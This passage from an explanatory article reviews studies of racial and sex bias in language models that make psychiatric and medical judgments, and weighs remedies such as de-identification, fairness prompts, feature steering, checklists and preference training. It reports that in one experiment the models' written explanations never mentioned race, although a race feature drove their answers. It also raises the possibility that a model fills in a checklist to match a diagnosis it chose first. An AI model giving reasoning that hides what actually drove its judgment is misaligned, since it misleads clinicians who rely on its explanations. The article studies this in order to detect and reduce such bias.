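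The link to decisions is doubtful, though. According to the abstract, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices, but the odds ratios in the results are all below 1 (0.17 for race), which means they predicted *fewer* such choices. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training and subtle bias doesn't. A simpler possibility is that they coded one of the two measures backward. The association between wealth and good patients was also strong (0.56), but it had little effect on decisions (0.12).

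Both word tests forced the models to assign every word to a group, and neither asked for a psychiatric diagnosis. Neither study compared a model before and after the later training, so we can't tell from them whether that training weakened the associations, strengthened them or left them unchanged. Bai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it might strengthen some of them, because human raters usually compare two answers and people's biases tend to be stronger in comparisons.

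### Race inside the model

Researchers can also look for race in a model's internal activity. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into thousands of "features" that each tend to be active for a certain kind of text. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and looked for the feature that best predicted whether the patient was Black.

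In both models, the feature was active for phrases such as "African American" and for illnesses more common among Black patients. It was also active for mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

To test whether the feature affected the models' answers, the researchers increased its activity while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' written explanations never mentioned race as a reason, and one cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

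This shows that the feature can cause biased answers, which the word tests could not show. But because the feature also responds to guns and arrests, increasing it may have directly activated the concept of violence as well as race. The researchers also chose how much to change the feature partly for the effect on the answers, so the size of the increase is weak evidence of what would happen if a note simply described the patient as Black.

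In the experiment closest to psychiatry, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025, *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*) altered the internal activity that represents a patient's gender, and this changed the models' predictions of the patient's risk of depression. In the three open models they studied, they could reliably control the represented gender by changing a small part of the network, but the representation of race was more spread out, which would make it harder to remove.

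### Removing the patient's identity

The simplest remedy is to delete the patient's race and sex from the case before giving it to the model. Research on people provides some support for this, since the psychiatrists in Loring and Powell's experiment were most accurate when they knew neither.

A model may be able to infer details of a patient's identity even after someone deletes them from the notes. Only 4.3% of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace used mentioned race. Even so, if we picked one Black and one White patient at random, the larger model's feature would be more active for the Black patient 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Deleting these details also doesn't fix notes that are too short or in which the clinician doubts the patient.

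Deletion can also remove useful information. A woman who becomes psychotic two weeks after giving birth may have a postpartum illness that needs urgent treatment. Valproate, a common drug for mania, can cause serious birth defects, so a model that isn't given the patient's sex could recommend it to someone who might become pregnant. In some communities, hearing a dead relative's voice is an ordinary part of grief, and a model that isn't given the patient's cultural background might be more likely to diagnose psychosis.

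A hospital could delete the racial label but keep details with a specific clinical use, such as a recent birth or the family's view of the patient's beliefs. Nobody appears to have tested whether this improves models' psychiatric diagnoses.

### Fairness instructions and second opinions

Another simple remedy is to tell the model to be fair. When Jia and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's average score on the word association test fell by 0.26. DeepSeek-V3's fell by 0.24, though chance could explain that result. Having GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek-V3's answers worked better, reducing the score by 0.47. But such an instruction is easy to follow when sorting words, because the stereotype is obvious.

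Ahsan and Wallace compared a fairness instruction with switching off the race feature. They first had the models invent patients with various conditions and counted how many of the patients were Black:

| Condition | No remedy | Fairness instruction | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

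Switching off the feature worked better here, though a Black share of 46% is probably still too high for cocaine abuse, since only about one in seven Americans is Black. The goal shouldn't be to reduce the share to zero, especially for fibroids and gestational hypertension, which are more common among Black women.

The results were different when the models judged written cases that stated the patient's race. For fibroids, the larger model's odds of answering "yes" were about 1.67 times as high for a Black patient as for a White patient with the same record. Switching off the race features reduced the ratio only to about 1.58, and made no difference in three of the five tests. The fairness instruction reduced the racial gap in four of the five tests.

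The fifth condition tested was cocaine abuse, the only psychiatric one in the group, since the DSM includes substance use disorders. There the instruction overcorrected and made the model considerably more likely to say that White patients were at risk. One test on a small model can't show that this would happen with schizophrenia, but it is a reason to check each diagnosis separately. In Gabriel and colleagues' study of mental health conversations, telling GPT-4 to ignore the poster's identity did not remove the racial gap in empathy.

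More reasoning before the answer helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues raised the reasoning setting on the model most affected by stigmatizing language in each of their four cases. This reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and helped less when the note contained a lot of such language. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral terms was less effective, apparently because the models missed much of the stigmatizing language. No published study has tested either method on psychiatric cases. A model's written reasoning also isn't a reliable way for clinicians to detect bias, since race never appeared in the Gemma models' reasoning.

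### Ruling out a mood disorder first

The remedy that best matches the suspected error is to make the model consider mood disorders before it can diagnose schizophrenia. The prompt could require it to list every period of psychosis and every period of mania or depression, and to state whether the patient was ever psychotic outside the periods of mania or depression. For each item, the model would quote the record or write "not recorded". If the timing was missing, it would have to ask about it instead of choosing a diagnosis.

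No published study appears to have tested whether this bias can be removed from a language model, but evidence from human diagnosis gives some reason for optimism. In Ford and Widiger's experiment, psychologists showed sex bias when they made an overall diagnosis but not when they judged individual features of a case. A depression screen also identified Black patients in New Jersey whose schizophrenia diagnoses may have been wrong, though a model would need questions about mania as well.

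However, the structured interviewers in Cincinnati often misdiagnosed Black men who had mood disorders. They disagreed with the blinded experts largely about timing, which the checklist would also ask about. A model might also choose schizophrenia first and fill in the checklist to match. Requiring quotations would make this easier to catch, because a clinician could compare them with the record.

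The main risk of the checklist is that the model might miss more cases of schizophrenia. Suppose it assesses 100 patients with mood disorders and 100 with schizophrenia. Without the checklist, it wrongly diagnoses schizophrenia in 20 of the first group and misses it in 10 of the second. With the checklist, it wrongly diagnoses 8 and misses 25. The total rises from 30 errors to 33, and more people with schizophrenia go without treatment. But if many of the 25 misses were requests for more information, the delay might be short and the checklist worthwhile. A test would need to count wrong diagnoses separately from cases where the model gave no diagnosis.

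### Training on preferred answers

Developers can also change the model itself through preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. To correct the suspected schizophrenia bias, they could use cases of psychotic mood disorders, varying whether the patient is Black or White. The preferred answer would always be the blinded experts' diagnosis, and the rejected answer would be schizophrenia.

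The experts matter because ordinary raters could reward the mistake the training is meant to correct. As in an audit, the cases also have to include Black and White patients who really have schizophrenia, or the model could learn never to diagnose it.

Researchers have used preference training to reduce biased language in general, but apparently no one has published a test of it on psychiatric diagnosis. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz) studied ways to reduce gender and ethnic bias using altered versions of difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Researchers could train a model on a psychiatric version of this case set and test it on a separate set of patients. The model might learn to ignore the word "Black" but still respond to a name, a dialect or doubtful wording in a note, so the test cases should include those too.
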